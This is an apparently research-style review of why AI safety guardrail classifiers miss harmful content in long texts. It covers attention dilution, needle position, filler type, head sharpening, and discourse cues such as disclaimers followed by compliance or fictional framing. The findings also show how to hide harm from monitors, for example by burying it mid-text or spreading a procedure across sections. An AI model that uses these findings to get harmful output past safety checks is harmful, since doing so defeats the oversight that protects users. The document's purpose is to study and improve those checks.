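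The control is an imperfect measure of the effect of length. A text made of hundreds of copies gives the guardrail hundreds of chances to detect the harm, which would hide any difficulty in finding a single passage in a long text. The 17.9-point fall may therefore understate how much length reduces detection of a single harmful passage. On the other hand, text this repetitive is unusual and could cause errors unrelated to length. The control does show that most of these guardrails can still flag a very long text when all of it is harmful.

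Recall also falls as the harmful content makes up a smaller share of the words. The guardrails catch 83.5% of harmful responses that make up at least half of the text, but 33.6% of those that make up less than 0.5%. For harmful prompts, the figures are 73.7% and 31.7%. A 100-word paragraph makes up less than 0.5% of any text longer than 20,000 words, so the most diluted texts are also among the longest. The control is therefore needed to separate the effect of dilution from that of length.

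### Worse judgement or more leniency?

Recall can fall because a guardrail gets worse at distinguishing harmful texts from safe ones, or because it becomes more likely to label any text safe, which would also reduce false alarms. The difference matters because an operator could correct the second problem by using a lower threshold for flagging long texts.

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes allow a rough check, because they give two combinations of recall and false alarms for the same model.

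| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 256 words | 87.9% | 15.3% |
| Loose, 256 words | 56.5% | 3.6% |
| Strict, 16,384 words | 62.8% | 8.7% |
| Strict, 32,768 words | 33.5% | 4.8% |

On the longest texts, strict mode's recall is 23 points lower than loose mode's on the shortest texts, and its false positive rate is slightly higher, so leniency can't explain that part of the loss. At 16,384 words, strict mode has a recall of 62.8% at a false positive rate of 8.7%. A straight line between the two modes' results on short texts gives a recall of about 70% at the same rate. Leniency could therefore explain most of strict mode's loss up to that length, and a lower threshold might recover much of it.

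gpt-oss-safeguard offers no such hope. Its false positive rate stays near 19% to 20% while its recall falls by 15 points, so it has become worse at separating the two classes.

### Where the needle sits

Detectors catch harmful content more often at the start or end of a text than in between. Chen and colleagues measure this difference as the average recall at the two ends minus the average at the three inner positions. As texts lengthen from 256 to 16,384 words, it grows from 6.7 to 30.9 points for prompts and from 0.1 to 17.9 points for responses.

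In responses, harmful passages at the start are detected best at every length, while detection at the end drops to about the level of the inner positions. If the end has no advantage at all, a harmful passage that opens a 16,384-word response scores roughly 36 points higher than one in the middle. The packing guide with one bad paragraph halfway through is therefore close to the worst case.

Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails look for the user's instructions at both ends of a prompt, but for safety cues at the beginning of a response. Guardrails could learn to rely on the beginning of a response from their training data, because nearly all the harmful responses in Lenin and colleagues' original data were harmful from the first token.

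Needles at the end lose their advantage in the longest prompts, as recall for them falls from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. The effect of position also varies widely by model. Averaged over 8,192 and 16,384 words, the recall gap between the ends and the inner positions is 44 points for NVIDIA's Nemotron Reasoning 4B and 38 points each for GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard. Position matters little for gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard, which catch most needles anywhere, or for WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which catch almost none.

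### What surrounds the needle

Recall is 1.7 to 4.5 points higher, depending on length, when the filler is on the same topic as the harmful content than when it is random. The effect is two to three times as large for responses as for prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is the only clear exception among the 15 configurations. Chen and colleagues think related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risky subject, but they have not tested this directly. Real responses mostly stay on one topic, so the random-filler results probably overstate the loss slightly.

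Chen and colleagues also replaced the English encyclopedia text with real conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia. They tested six guardrails on 800 of the benchmark's needles in each kind of filler. The first row below averages the same guardrails' results on the full set of needles.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia (calculated) | 78.6% | 28.8% | 49.8 |
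| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

The loss is large with every kind of filler, so it isn't specific to English encyclopedia prose. Harm is easiest to detect in code filler, perhaps because ordinary English stands out there. If so, this would help little with the password stealer, whose harmful parts are themselves code. Each recall figure rests on only about 50 harmful texts, because the 800 needles are spread evenly over eight lengths and two labels, so differences of a few points between the rows mean little.

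### Lengthening whole responses

Most needles in SafetyNIAH are short. Chen and colleagues made a second test from two datasets with longer responses, Qwen3GuardTest (681 words on average) and ReasoningShieldTest (810 words). They surrounded each response with Wikipedia text to bring the total to between 1,000 and 16,000 words. On average, the harmful response makes up roughly a tenth of the text, a larger share than in SafetyNIAH.

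Six guardrails reached a mean F1 of 51.8% on the first set and 53.6% on the second. Given the share of unsafe texts in each set, a program that flagged every text would score about 70% on the first, well above the guardrails' mean, and about 50% on the second.

However, the mean combines two very different groups. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard in strict mode and YuFeng-XGuard all score between 74% and 84% on both sets. Llama Guard 3 scores 49.3% and 44.9%, and the two Nemotron guardrails stay below 20%. Qwen3Guard's score on the first set may be higher because the Qwen team also built and labelled that dataset, but it scores even higher on the second set, which other researchers made. Some existing guardrails can therefore cope with long texts when the harmful part is several hundred words long.

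### Many harmful sentences instead of one passage

The hiring handbook has four discriminatory sentences in different chapters, so it is closer to Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test, which mixes many harmful sentences with harmless ones, than to a single-needle test. They took sentences from three datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked a model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The texts run from 600 to 6,000 tokens, with some at 15,000 and 30,000.

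The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are general instruction-following models with no extra training as guardrails. The task is also harder than giving a single verdict, because the model has to find each harmful sentence. A guardrail could flag the whole handbook after finding just one of its four harmful sentences. If it had an independent 40% chance of detecting each one, it would flag the handbook 87% of the time. In practice the chances are probably linked, because a model that misses one discreetly worded sentence is likely to miss the others.

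Ghorbanpour and Fraser first gave the models each sentence on its own. The models caught most of the harm but raised many false alarms. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech dataset, where only 38% are hate speech. When given a list of sentences, the models flagged a share much closer to the true one but often picked the wrong sentences. Recall was lower than for single sentences, and precision was sometimes higher. Some of the recall lost in a longer text therefore came from indiscriminate flagging, so any method that judges a text piece by piece risks raising many false alarms.

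The dilution test kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell as harmless sentences were added. This agrees with SafetyNIAH's main result, which came from different models and a different task.

In another experiment they fixed the length and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision kept rising, but macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, levelled off or fell beyond a share of about 25% because the models flagged too many of the remaining harmless sentences. The paper's finding that performance "peaks at moderate harmful prevalence" therefore applies to the average across both classes, while detection of harmful sentences kept improving. Even the lowest share, 5%, is about three times the share in a handbook with four bad sentences out of 250.

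In texts of 1,500 tokens, the models found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Mistral, however, did slightly better in the middle third on two datasets. Both studies thus find that harm is easier to detect at the start of a text, although in SafetyNIAH's prompts it is also easier to detect at the end.

Implicit harm, which a sentence conveys without slurs or open insults, was harder to find than explicit harm. When Qwen2.5 saw one sentence at a time from the offensive language dataset, it caught 87% of explicit sentences and 59% of implicit ones. Explicit harm was still easier to find at 1,500 tokens. Both the wording and the length of the text therefore make a discreetly worded instruction in a long handbook harder to detect, although Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not test whether length reduces detection of implicit harm more than detection of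 explicit harm.

### Larger models and much longer inputs

All the guardrails and general models above have at most 20 billion parameters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several of Google's larger commercial models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long prompts by adding such a request to the code of several software projects. The harmless prompts they made in a similar way average more than 900,000 tokens.

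| Detector | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. Like the guardrails in SafetyNIAH, this probe was trained on short examples and failed on long ones. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, got much worse at detection in long texts. Flash and Pro did not get worse, which is good evidence that a large loss isn't inevitable.

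This is still a favourable test for the large models. The harmful request always comes before the code, after it, or just before the last project, never in the middle. A direct request surrounded by code is also easier to recognise than a harmful paragraph in an essay whose other paragraphs are similar. The short and long prompts contain different attacks, so small differences between the columns mean little.

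### Extra documents in the prompt

The surrounding text can also be in the prompt while the response stays the same. This happens in retrieval-augmented generation, where a product looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested how such documents affect three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and counted how often a guardrail changed its verdict.

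Guardrails that judged the question changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Guardrails that judged the response changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases, although the response was identical both times. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand, and 64% of those were from right to wrong.

The researchers interpret this as guardrails often missing harm they had previously caught. For responses, though, the documents made verdicts less stable in both directions. In a larger hand-checked sample that also included responses to harmless questions, 46.5% of the changes were from "safe" to "unsafe". In the 30 Llama Guard 3 changes that the researchers checked for harmful questions, the guardrail got more verdicts right with the documents than without them.

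The amount of added text mattered little. gpt-oss-20B changed its verdict on 12.4% of responses with one document and 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails showed even smaller increases. In SafetyNIAH, by contrast, detection declined steadily with length, probably because the filler there is part of the text the guardrail has to judge. Here the documents are in the user's message and the guardrail is told to judge only the agent's reply, so they can distract the guardrail but don't add to the text it judges.

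Relevant documents changed the verdicts of four of the five output guardrails more often than random documents did, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. In SafetyNIAH, related filler slightly improved recall. These results are compatible because the first measure counts verdict changes in either direction, while recall counts only the harmful content caught. Relevant text might make guardrails more likely to flag content in both settings, which would raise recall and change more verdicts.

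On harmless questions, the documents changed input guardrails' verdicts in about 14% of cases, and two-thirds of those changes corrected false alarms. Together with the missed harmful questions, this suggests that encyclopedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe". SafetyNIAH shows a similar drift in the 11 configurations where false alarms fall as the text gets longer. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents made output verdicts somewhat more stable for all five models but did not solve the problem.

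### Responses that are long to begin with

An inserted needle has no connection to the text around it. For example, a paragraph about making a weapon may sit between an article on a Belgian village and one on a species of moth. The abrupt change of subject and style could make the needle easier to detect, so recall might be lower in a smoothly written response. Recall could also be higher, because a real response usually contains earlier signs of its subject and returns to it later. The small benefit of related filler supports the second possibility, but related encyclopedia passages are not one continuous text.

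Wikipedia filler also never completes a harmful procedure that the needle began, as the rest of the text does in the password stealer example, or condemns the needle, as the historian's commentary does. SafetyNIAH's false positive rates therefore cover only safe needles among bland articles, and can't show how often guardrails flag a long text that quotes harmful material for a good reason.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly synthetic and call for datasets of naturally occurring long texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that their lists of unrelated sentences may make the task easier than a flowing narrative would. The long-text test in *AprielGuard* (2025) has 282 cases of up to 32,000 tokens, which were also made by adding harmful passages to harmless content.

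Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two streaming detectors on complete responses at their original length. Their paper is also called *TRACE* but is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' test set. The detectors read the activations of the model writing the response. The responses came from three models of about 8 billion parameters, answering prompts from two safety datasets. Garg and colleagues sorted the harmful and safe responses separately by length and divided each group into fifths.

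Garg and colleagues do not report a general fall in recall on longer responses. On one dataset, S-Eval, most of both detectors' false alarms came in the longest fifth of the safe responses. A streaming detector flags a response if the risk score crosses the threshold even once, so a longer response has more chances to cause a false alarm. In Garg and colleagues' own detector, the score can only rise as the response continues. If each harmless token added a 0.05% risk, the total would reach 22% after 500 tokens and 63% after 2,000, which is above the detector's usual threshold of 50%.

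This is the opposite of the problem in SafetyNIAH, where guardrails mostly miss harm in long texts and false alarms stay level. But these detectors work differently from guardrails that read a finished text and give one verdict. The responses are also fairly short. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, they average about 725 tokens, or roughly 540 words, based on the published counts. Most of the average loss in SafetyNIAH occurs in texts much longer than that.

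## Why does surrounding text weaken the verdict?

A guardrail model produces its verdict at the last token of its input. Information from the rest of the text reaches that token through attention, a fixed total divided among all the tokens. Encyclopedia filler takes some of this attention even when it has nothing to do with the policy, so a harmful passage gets less attention as the text around it grows. Chen and colleagues argue that this attention dilution causes most of the loss of recall in SafetyNIAH.

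### How harm and filler share attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads, which copy information into a token from the tokens before it. A head first gives each earlier token a score, by comparing a "query" computed from the receiving token with a "key" computed from the earlier one. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the tokens' information in proportion to them. The weights come from the same softmax function that turns a guardrail's final scores into probabilities:

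a_j = exp(e_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(e_k / τ)

Here e_j is the score of token j, a_j is its weight, and τ is a temperature, normally 1. The weights add up to 1, and no token's weight is exactly zero.

Suppose a text has 50 harmful tokens with an attention score of 2 and filler tokens with a score of 0. Each harmful token then counts exp(2) = 7.39 times as much as a filler token. In a 250-token text, the harmful tokens contribute 50 × 7.39 = 369 to the total weight and the 200 filler tokens contribute 200, so the harmful tokens receive 65% of the attention. In a 32,000-token text, the filler contributes 31,950 and the harmful tokens receive only 1.1%, even though each one still counts 7.39 times as much as a filler token.

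The harmful tokens would need to score 7.1 above the filler, instead of 2, to keep 65% of the attention in the longer text. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in general, guaranteeing a fixed share of attention regardless of the filler requires a score gap that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

Models can't keep widening the gap between attention scores as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a transformer's attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so every token's weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. They also found that the spread between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across heads in two of Google's Gemma models, measured on about 4,000 tokens of code. With a spread of 5.7, the 50 harmful tokens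 could take at most 32% of the attention in the 32,000-token text, even if they all had the highest possible score and all the filler had the lowest. But one head in the larger model had a spread of 32.7, enough to keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens at any length a guardrail is likely to process, so the proof doesn't imply that detection has to fail at 32,000 tokens.

### Attention, margin and verdict in six guardrails

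Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama Guard 3, Nemotron Guard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. For each harmful text, they averaged the attention from the decision token (the last token before the verdict) over all heads and layers, then measured how much went to the needle, the filler and everything else, such as the template and the policy.

As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the needle's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guardrail. The filler's share rose steadily, while the share of the template and policy fell slightly in most models, so the needle lost attention to the filler rather than to the template.

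The loss is much smaller than in the worked example, where the harmful share falls 57-fold. The example gives every head the same score gap, but real heads vary widely, and a few very selective ones can keep the average from falling as far.

The logit margin, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", also shrank on average in all six guardrails. In several of them, the margin for many harmful texts went from positive to negative, which changed the verdict to "safe".

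The control texts, made of copies of one needle, show no such general decline. Most guardrails' margins stayed level or rose slightly as these texts grew. The needle's share of attention also rose, but that is nearly automatic in a text with no filler. Chen and colleagues conclude from these texts that recall does not drop without dilution. However, they report an average drop of 17.9 points on them across 13 guardrails, so their conclusion can be right only if the guardrails outside these six account for most of that drop.

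The researchers also tested whether attention, margin and recall move together for reasons other than length. They averaged each quantity for every combination of six guardrails and eight lengths, giving 48 data points. They then used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after accounting for a third, in this case the logarithm of length.

| Quantities compared | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
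|---|---|---|
| Attention to the needle and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the needle and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but they don't prove it. Chen and colleagues call them evidence of "mediation consistency, not strict causality", because some unmeasured factor could drive all three quantities. For example, each guardrail supplies eight of the 48 points, and one with better training data might have both more attention on the needle and a higher margin without the first causing the second. The link between margin and recall is also close to true by definition, since the sign of the margin normally decides the verdict.

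### The heads that carry the signal

Attention to the needle is unevenly spread across heads. The 5% of heads that attend to it most account for 28% to 52% of the total, depending on the guardrail.

A head can have a lot of attention on the needle just because it has a lot on everything. To find heads that favour the needle, Chen and colleagues computed a selectivity ratio:

σ = (attention to needle / needle tokens) / (attention to filler / filler tokens)

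A head that treats harm and filler alike has a ratio of 1. In the worked example, the ratio is 7.39 at both lengths, even though the harm's share of attention falls sharply. The researchers ranked every head by this ratio at each of the eight lengths and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these specialised heads are 40% to 70% of the way through the layers.

Studies of general models have found similar heads. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ by one harmful word and finds heads whose attention shifts to that word. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval heads, which pick out the passage a model needs for its next step. They asked Qwen3-8B to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90% to about 20%. The retrieval heads still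 ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but the absolute amount of attention on it fell sharply and its signal became too weak, much as Chen and colleagues propose for guardrails.

Safety training may have strengthened heads that already existed. Chen and colleagues compared each guardrail with the general model its developers started from. At 32,768 words, the guardrail's leading heads had 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention on the needle as the general model's. The two models' full rankings of heads were similar, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. This agrees with *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), which reports overlapping safety heads in models trained from the same base.

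Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training amplifies existing pathways rather than creating new ones. This conclusion seems too strong for some of the guardrails. Their overlap measure implies that Nemotron Guard V2 and V3 share about 63% of their leading heads with their base model, but Llama Guard 3 shares only about 23% and YuFeng-XGuard about 17%. In those two, safety training seems to have changed which heads matter most.

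### Hiding the filler and boosting the needle

Experiments that change the attention directly are better evidence of cause. Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments on harmful texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words.

The first experiment blocked attention to parts of the text. With everything visible, the six guardrails flagged 47.8% of the texts. With only the harmful needle and the template visible, they flagged 70.2%. With the needle hidden and an equal amount of random filler visible instead, they flagged 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore improves detection only if the needle remains visible.

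The 24.0% flagged is odd because the visible text in that condition contains no harm and other guardrails had screened the filler. These flags are effectively false alarms, and some of the 47.8% flagged with everything visible may also have been flagged for something other than the harm. The 47.8% is also higher than expected from the main test, where the same six guardrails average 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. This experiment must have used an easier mix of texts or a different way of reading the verdict, but its three conditions can still be compared with each other.

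The second experiment left all the text visible and multiplied the attention from the decision token to the needle in the specialised heads only. Multiplying it by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered recall. The specialised heads therefore do affect the verdict. The random heads are a fairly easy comparison, though, because they pay so little attention to the needle that even eight times as much is very little.

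Even the largest attention boost recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did, so filler probably weakens the verdict in other ways too. The experiment changed attention only at the decision token, but filler also dilutes attention at every earlier token that feeds information into it.

### Is it the filler, or what the filler contains?

Kramár and colleagues provide independent evidence. Their attention probe missed 87.9% of cyberattack requests in long prompts. It combines evidence from all the tokens with softmax weights, so harmless code can dilute a harmful request, just as filler does inside a guardrail. Using each head's highest-scoring token instead of the weighted average removes this dilution, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. When they trained a probe with softmax weights and then made this change, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged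 44% of the long harmless prompts, up from 0%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that neutral filler does much damage. The study placed sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small general models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was other sentences of the same form. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word.

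Liu's results still support the link between attention and failure. Across 126,473 trials, attention to the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the correct sentence's share of attention in the selected heads fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. Like Chen and colleagues, Liu measured this relationship without changing the attention, so the results show that attention predicts loss but not that it causes it.

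The disagreement about neutral filler probably comes from differences between the tasks. Liu's question repeats, almost word for word, the sentence that contains the answer, which should give that sentence a very high score. A guardrail has only a general policy to compare the text against, and a discreetly worded instruction to reject job applicants may resemble that policy only slightly more than the surrounding payroll advice does. When the score gap is that small, ordinary filler is enough to obscure the instruction.

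In SafetyNIAH, filler on the same topic as the harm slightly improved recall. If competition for attention were the main problem for guardrails too, this filler should have hurt recall the most. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which making 10 of 100 documents misleadingly similar to the right one cuts attention to the right one by 76%. Related filler may have helped in SafetyNIAH because a passage on a risky subject, unlike a rival code, still pushes the model towards the right answer.

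Length may also reduce accuracy without any dilution. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, extended exam questions with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions exactly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers blocked all attention to the added text. Liu found that such blocking can itself reduce accuracy, because it leaves large gaps between token positions that do not occur in training. In the secret-code task, blocking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. If Chen and colleagues' masking left similar gaps, their 70.2% may understate how well guardrails judge the needle on its own.

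*FocuSFT* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models put much of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens contain, and favour the two ends over the middle. This could explain why content in the middle gets little attention to begin with. It explains less well the decline with length in the six guardrails, because there the filler gained attention and the template mostly lost it.

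### Sharpening the specialised heads

If the specialised heads still rank harm above filler, exaggerating their preferences should restore some of the lost signal. Chen and colleagues do this with attention-head sharpening, which lowers the temperature in those heads and leaves the others alone:

A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / (τ √d))

where q_i is the query of the receiving token, k_j is the key of token j, d is the length of those vectors, and τ is less than 1. The method needs no retraining and, unlike the boosting experiment, doesn't require knowing where the harm is.

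Halving the temperature doubles every score. In the 32,000-token example, the score gap between the harmful text and the filler grows from 2 to 4, and the harmful text's share of attention rises from 1.1% to 7.9%. Two variations on the example show that the benefit depends on what the filler contains.

| Filler in the 32,000-token text | Harm's share at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
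| All filler tokens score 0 | 1.1% | 7.9% | 82% |
| 1,000 filler tokens score 2, like the harm | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| One filler token scores 5 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 0.03% |

In the last row, strong sharpening puts nearly all the attention on one irrelevant token. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) warns of this, and Veličković and colleagues advise against setting the temperature of a trained model to zero for the same reason. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.5 gave the best average F1 across the six guardrails at every length.

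The main results use a temperature and number of heads chosen separately for each guardrail, length range and type of text. Sharpening raised the average score over five long-text tests by 12.6 points. Three of the tests use F1, and the other two, which contain only attacks, use recall.

| Guardrail | SafetyNIAH F1, original | SafetyNIAH F1, sharpened | Mean gain over five tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
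| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 48.4% | 75.0% | 28.1 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 53.8% | 75.6% | 26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 63.5% | 11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9% | 79.0% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 80.3% | 83.3% | 1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8% | 82.1% | 1.3 |
| Mean | 64.9% | 76.4% | 12.6 |

The two Nemotron guardrails account for most of the average gain, and the two guardrails that started out best barely improve. A program that flagged every SafetyNIAH text would have an F1 of about 73%, so the average of 76.4% after sharpening is still modest. Sharpening only partly offsets the effect of length. The best single setting raises average F1 at 32,768 words from 40.2% to 56.2%, but the guardrails average 82.7% at 256 words without sharpening. Sharpening also helps in other filler, by 8.6 points in source code, 10.5 in Chinese and 12.0 in conversations.

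On SafetyNIAH, sharpening raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 21.9%. On the two tests built from longer responses, the rate fell from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. Sharpening runs the original guardrail first and keeps every "unsafe" verdict, so it can't withdraw a false alarm. The rate can fall only when sharpening replaces unreadable answers, which count as errors, with readable ones. Nemotron Guard V3 often gave unreadable answers on the longest texts, so part of its large gain may come from repairing its output format.

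Running a second pass on texts that the first pass doesn't flag also requires more computation. The guardrail processes 1.48 times as many tokens as usual for 256-word texts and 1.76 times as many for 32,768-word texts. The operator must be able to change the attention computation inside the model, which requires open weights, so a customer who reaches a guardrail only through a company's web service can't use the method.

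A fixed temperature also doesn't adjust for the length of the text. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a method that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of items, so longer texts get more sharpening. In the worked example, a factor that left the 250-token text unchanged would raise the harm's share in the 32,000-token text to about 6%.

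Ye and colleagues instead use retrieval heads to pick the tokens most relevant to the next step, then raise only those tokens' scores in every head. On the path-following task at 32,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 21% to 33%, while lowering the temperature in all heads reduced it to 19%. They tested general models answering questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a guardrail, where it might select any passage that merely sounds dangerous.

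## Why is discourse structure hard for guardrail models?

Sharpening attention helps a guardrail model notice a harmful passage, but the model sometimes also has to work out how that passage relates to the rest of the text. A history chapter, for example, may quote a violent speech to condemn it. Linguists call the relations between the parts of a text its discourse structure.

### Rhetorical Structure Theory

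Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson set out in 1988, is the most widely used way to describe the structure of a whole document. *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?* (Liu, Aoyama and Zeldes, 2023) and *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) summarize it.

An analyst cuts the text into elementary discourse units, which are usually clauses, then joins neighbouring segments with a named relation, such as cause, condition or elaboration. In most relations, one segment is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is the satellite, which supports it. A few relations, such as list, join segments of equal importance. Each joined pair becomes a larger segment that can join its neighbour, until a single tree covers the whole text. If every relation joins exactly two segments, a text of n elementary units has n − 1 relations.

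Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) defines relations by the effect the writer seems to want to have on the reader. Two analysts can therefore agree about every fact in a text and still disagree about its discourse tree.

### One quotation, two verdicts

Here is an invented passage from a history essay, cut into five segments:

1. In 1934 the party's newspaper reported
2. that immigrants had poisoned the town's wells.
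3. The town's water records show no sign of poison,
4. and the editor later told a court
5. that he had invented the story.

The tree has four relations.

| Segments joined | Relation | Nucleus | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Attribution | 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | Attribution | 5 | 4 |
| 3 and 4–5 | Joint (two facts side by side) | Both | None |
| 1–2 and 3–5 | Antithesis | 3–5 | 1–2 |

The verdict depends on the last relation. The passage presents the accusation in order to refute it, and the refutation is the main point, so the passage is safe under a policy against hateful claims.

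If we change segment 3 to "The town's water records show clear signs of poison" and segment 5 to "that he had witnessed the crime", segments 3 to 5 support the accusation. The first two segments and three of the four relations stay the same, but the last relation becomes evidence and its nucleus moves to segments 1 and 2. The passage now spreads a hateful claim, so the correct verdict changes to "unsafe".

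Attribution doesn't distinguish the two versions. "The newspaper reported" shows who made the accusation but not whether the essay's writer agrees with it. A guardrail that treated attribution as a sign of safety would pass both versions, and one that reacted only to the accusation would flag both. Neither version has a word like "but" or "indeed" before segment 3, so a reader has to infer the relation from the content.

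The order of the segments may also matter. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the tokens of the accusation can draw on "the newspaper reported" but not on the refutation that follows. Only later tokens, including the one that produces the verdict, can combine the accusation with the refutation. A warning before a quotation is therefore probably easier for a guardrail to use than a refutation after it, though this is a guess based on the architecture rather than a measured result.

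### Other relations that matter for safety

A disclaimer followed by compliance also uses contrast, but to the opposite effect. A response might begin "Breaking into a car is a crime and I can't encourage it" and continue "That said, start with the rear window". In RST terms, the disclaimer is the satellite of a concession and the instructions are the nucleus. A guardrail that relies on opening words would mistake the response for a refusal. Rao and colleagues found that an early version of WildGuard had trouble with similar responses.

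A single sentence of fictional framing can change how thousands of words should be read. If a response begins by introducing a novel about a chemist, that sentence is background to the whole story, and the relation sits near the top of the discourse tree. The framing means that a threat from one character to another isn't a real threat, but if the chemist explains a working recipe for a poison, the recipe still works outside the novel.

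A writer can refute a claim or reject an attitude, but instructions still work even if the writer quotes or condemns them. Discourse relations therefore matter a great deal for hate speech, misinformation and praise of violence, but much less for weapon instructions.

The policy also affects which mentions count as violations. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion under which text is unsafe only if it gives explicit, actionable details of a procedure. Some models still blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure. Many real policies would block those requests too, so the models' error was failing to follow the stated criterion.

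A procedure can also continue across sections. Suppose a guide to email marketing explains in chapter 2 how to copy a company's house style and in chapter 5 how to register a web address. Chapter 8 then suggests doing both for a bank and asking its customers to log in. RST handles this case poorly because it joins only neighbouring segments, so it represents the link between chapters 2 and 8 only as part of a general relation between large blocks of text. The password stealer from earlier sections is even harder, since its harm lies in data passing between two functions. A guardrail that identified RST relations perfectly would do better on the history essay but might still miss the marketing guide and the password stealer.

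### How little one label teaches about relations

Segments average about eight and nine tokens in the two largest English collections of RST trees, based on counts from Liu and colleagues. A 5,000-word response would therefore have roughly 600 segments and almost as many relations, all covered by a single response-level label.

The model could learn the difference between the two well-poisoning essays from labels alone if it saw many such pairs. Without them, it can do nearly as well by flagging every text that contains a hateful claim. Suppose that 95 of every 100 such training texts endorse the claim and five refute it. Flagging all 100 is then right 95% of the time. The model can correct some of the other five through shortcuts, such as treating the word "historian" as a sign that a text is safe, without learning anything about refutation.

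The labels on those five texts may also be wrong. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that researchers typically build such datasets by searching for keywords and asking annotators whether each text contains hateful or rude language. An annotator who answers literally will say yes to a text that quotes hateful language in order to reject it. Earlier work had found such texts mislabelled as toxic.

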